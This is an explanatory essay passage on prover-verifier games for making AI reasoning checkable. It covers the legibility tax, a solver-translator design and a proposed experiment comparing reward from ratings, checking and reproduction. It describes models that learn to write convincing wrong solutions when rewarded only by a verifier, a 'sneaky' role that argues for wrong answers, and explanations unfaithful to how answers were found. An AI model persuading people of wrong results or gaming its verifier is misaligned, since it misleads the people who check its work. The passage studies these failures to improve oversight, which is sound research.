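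Kirchner and colleagues tested the helpful prover's solutions on 75 people, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was right. When the researchers trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge with each round. By the end, they were as easy for people to judge as the original model's, and more of them were right.

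This is better evidence than most experiments with simulated readers provide, because training against a small model also helped people. The evidence that people found the sneaky solutions harder to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

Much of the reward's resistance to persuasion comes from the answer key. When the researchers rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone, it learned to write convincing wrong solutions, and its accuracy eventually fell below 20 per cent. Retraining the verifier on those solutions usually delayed the next collapse. In the pilot, this version didn't significantly improve people's judgements. The verifier's size also mattered. One about a thousandth of the prover's size worked well, but one a tenth of that size made training unstable, and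 one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

The checkable model was also less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, estimate it at about 20 percentage points, with 60 per cent of answers right instead of 80.

### Separating solving from explaining

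Kirchner and colleagues suspected that some of the accuracy lost by training for legibility could be avoided, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without any legibility requirement and training another to rewrite the solution so that people could check it.

Kim and Lee built a version of this with small models. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solutions for a verifier while keeping the final answer. The translator also had a "sneaky" role, in which it saw the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a wrong one.

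| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 new problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of that game didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of its poor result. They also found that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but they didn't test whether people could check them.

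About 43 per cent of the solutions the translator rewrites end in a wrong answer, which it is meant to keep while making the solution checkable. In training, a translation of a wrong answer loses reward if it is more convincing than average. After training, there is no answer key to apply this penalty, so the reader has to notice the error. Kim and Lee call the translator faithful only in the sense that its final answer matches the solver's. Its explanation may have little to do with how the solver found that answer.

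Checking and reproducing would catch different faults at the hospital. A checker reading the model's code might spot in ten minutes that it never removes duplicates, while someone reproducing the work from the page could spend an afternoon and repeat the mistake. But the checker might accept a page that doesn't explain how to group the ages, because she never has to group them.

### An experiment that would decide the question

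As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between a model trained on whether people can reproduce its work and the same model trained on ratings. Shu and colleagues, who ran the closest experiment, didn't plant wrong results to see whether people would accept them.

A suitable experiment would use data analyses like the readmission one, short enough to finish in an hour and with independently audited answers. Researchers would keep one copy of a model untrained and train four others:

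- The ratings copy earns reward when analysts rate its pages highly.
- The checking copy earns reward when analysts accept its right results, and loses reward when they accept its wrong ones.
- One reproduction copy earns reward when analysts get the audited figure.
- The other reproduction copy earns reward when analysts get the model's own figure.

Training on reproduction needs both versions because they should behave very differently when the model is wrong. Each trained copy should have the same budget for human time, since a developer could collect more ratings than reproduction attempts for the same money. At \$20 an hour, \$400,000 would buy 20,000 one-hour attempts or 240,000 five-minute ratings. The researchers could train a predictor on each set of responses, as Shu and colleagues did, and use its predictions as rewards.

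In the test, every copy would explain the same finished analyses of new problems. Half of the analyses would contain one planted error: a miscalculation, a flawed method or a one-sided choice of comparison. Independent reviewers should confirm that the planted errors are real and that the analyses contain no others. Pointing out an error instead of explaining the result should count in a copy's favour. The test should also include mistakes the copies make themselves, because planted errors may be easier to notice.

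Analysts who don't know which copy wrote a page would read it, decide whether to accept the result and state their confidence. They would then try to reproduce the work and give both judgments again. They shouldn't learn the right answers until the end, because in the study by Jones and colleagues, feedback greatly changed people's trust. A separate group would try to reproduce the work without a page, as a baseline.

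The most important measure is how many wrong results people accept, read alongside how many right results they accept, because a page that made people suspicious of everything would otherwise score well. The researchers would also record how often people reproduce the right results, on both the original problem and a transfer case. They could score people's confidence with the Brier score, $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the person's stated probability that the result is right and $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and being 90 per cent confident in a wrong result scores 0.81, while being 60 per cent confident in it scores 0.36.

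By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent in the share of wrong results that readers accept would take about 385 readers for each copy. Five copies, with separate readers for right and wrong results, would need 3,850 people. At an hour each, they would cost about \$77,000, which is small compared with the cost of the training.

If the argument for reproduction is right, people should accept fewer wrong results from the copy trained against audited figures than from the ratings copy, even before they attempt the work. Attempting the work should expose most miscalculations, whichever copy wrote the page. Flawed methods are the hardest test for the copy trained to match its own figures. When its method is flawed, people may accept more of its wrong results after the attempt than before, because they have reproduced them.
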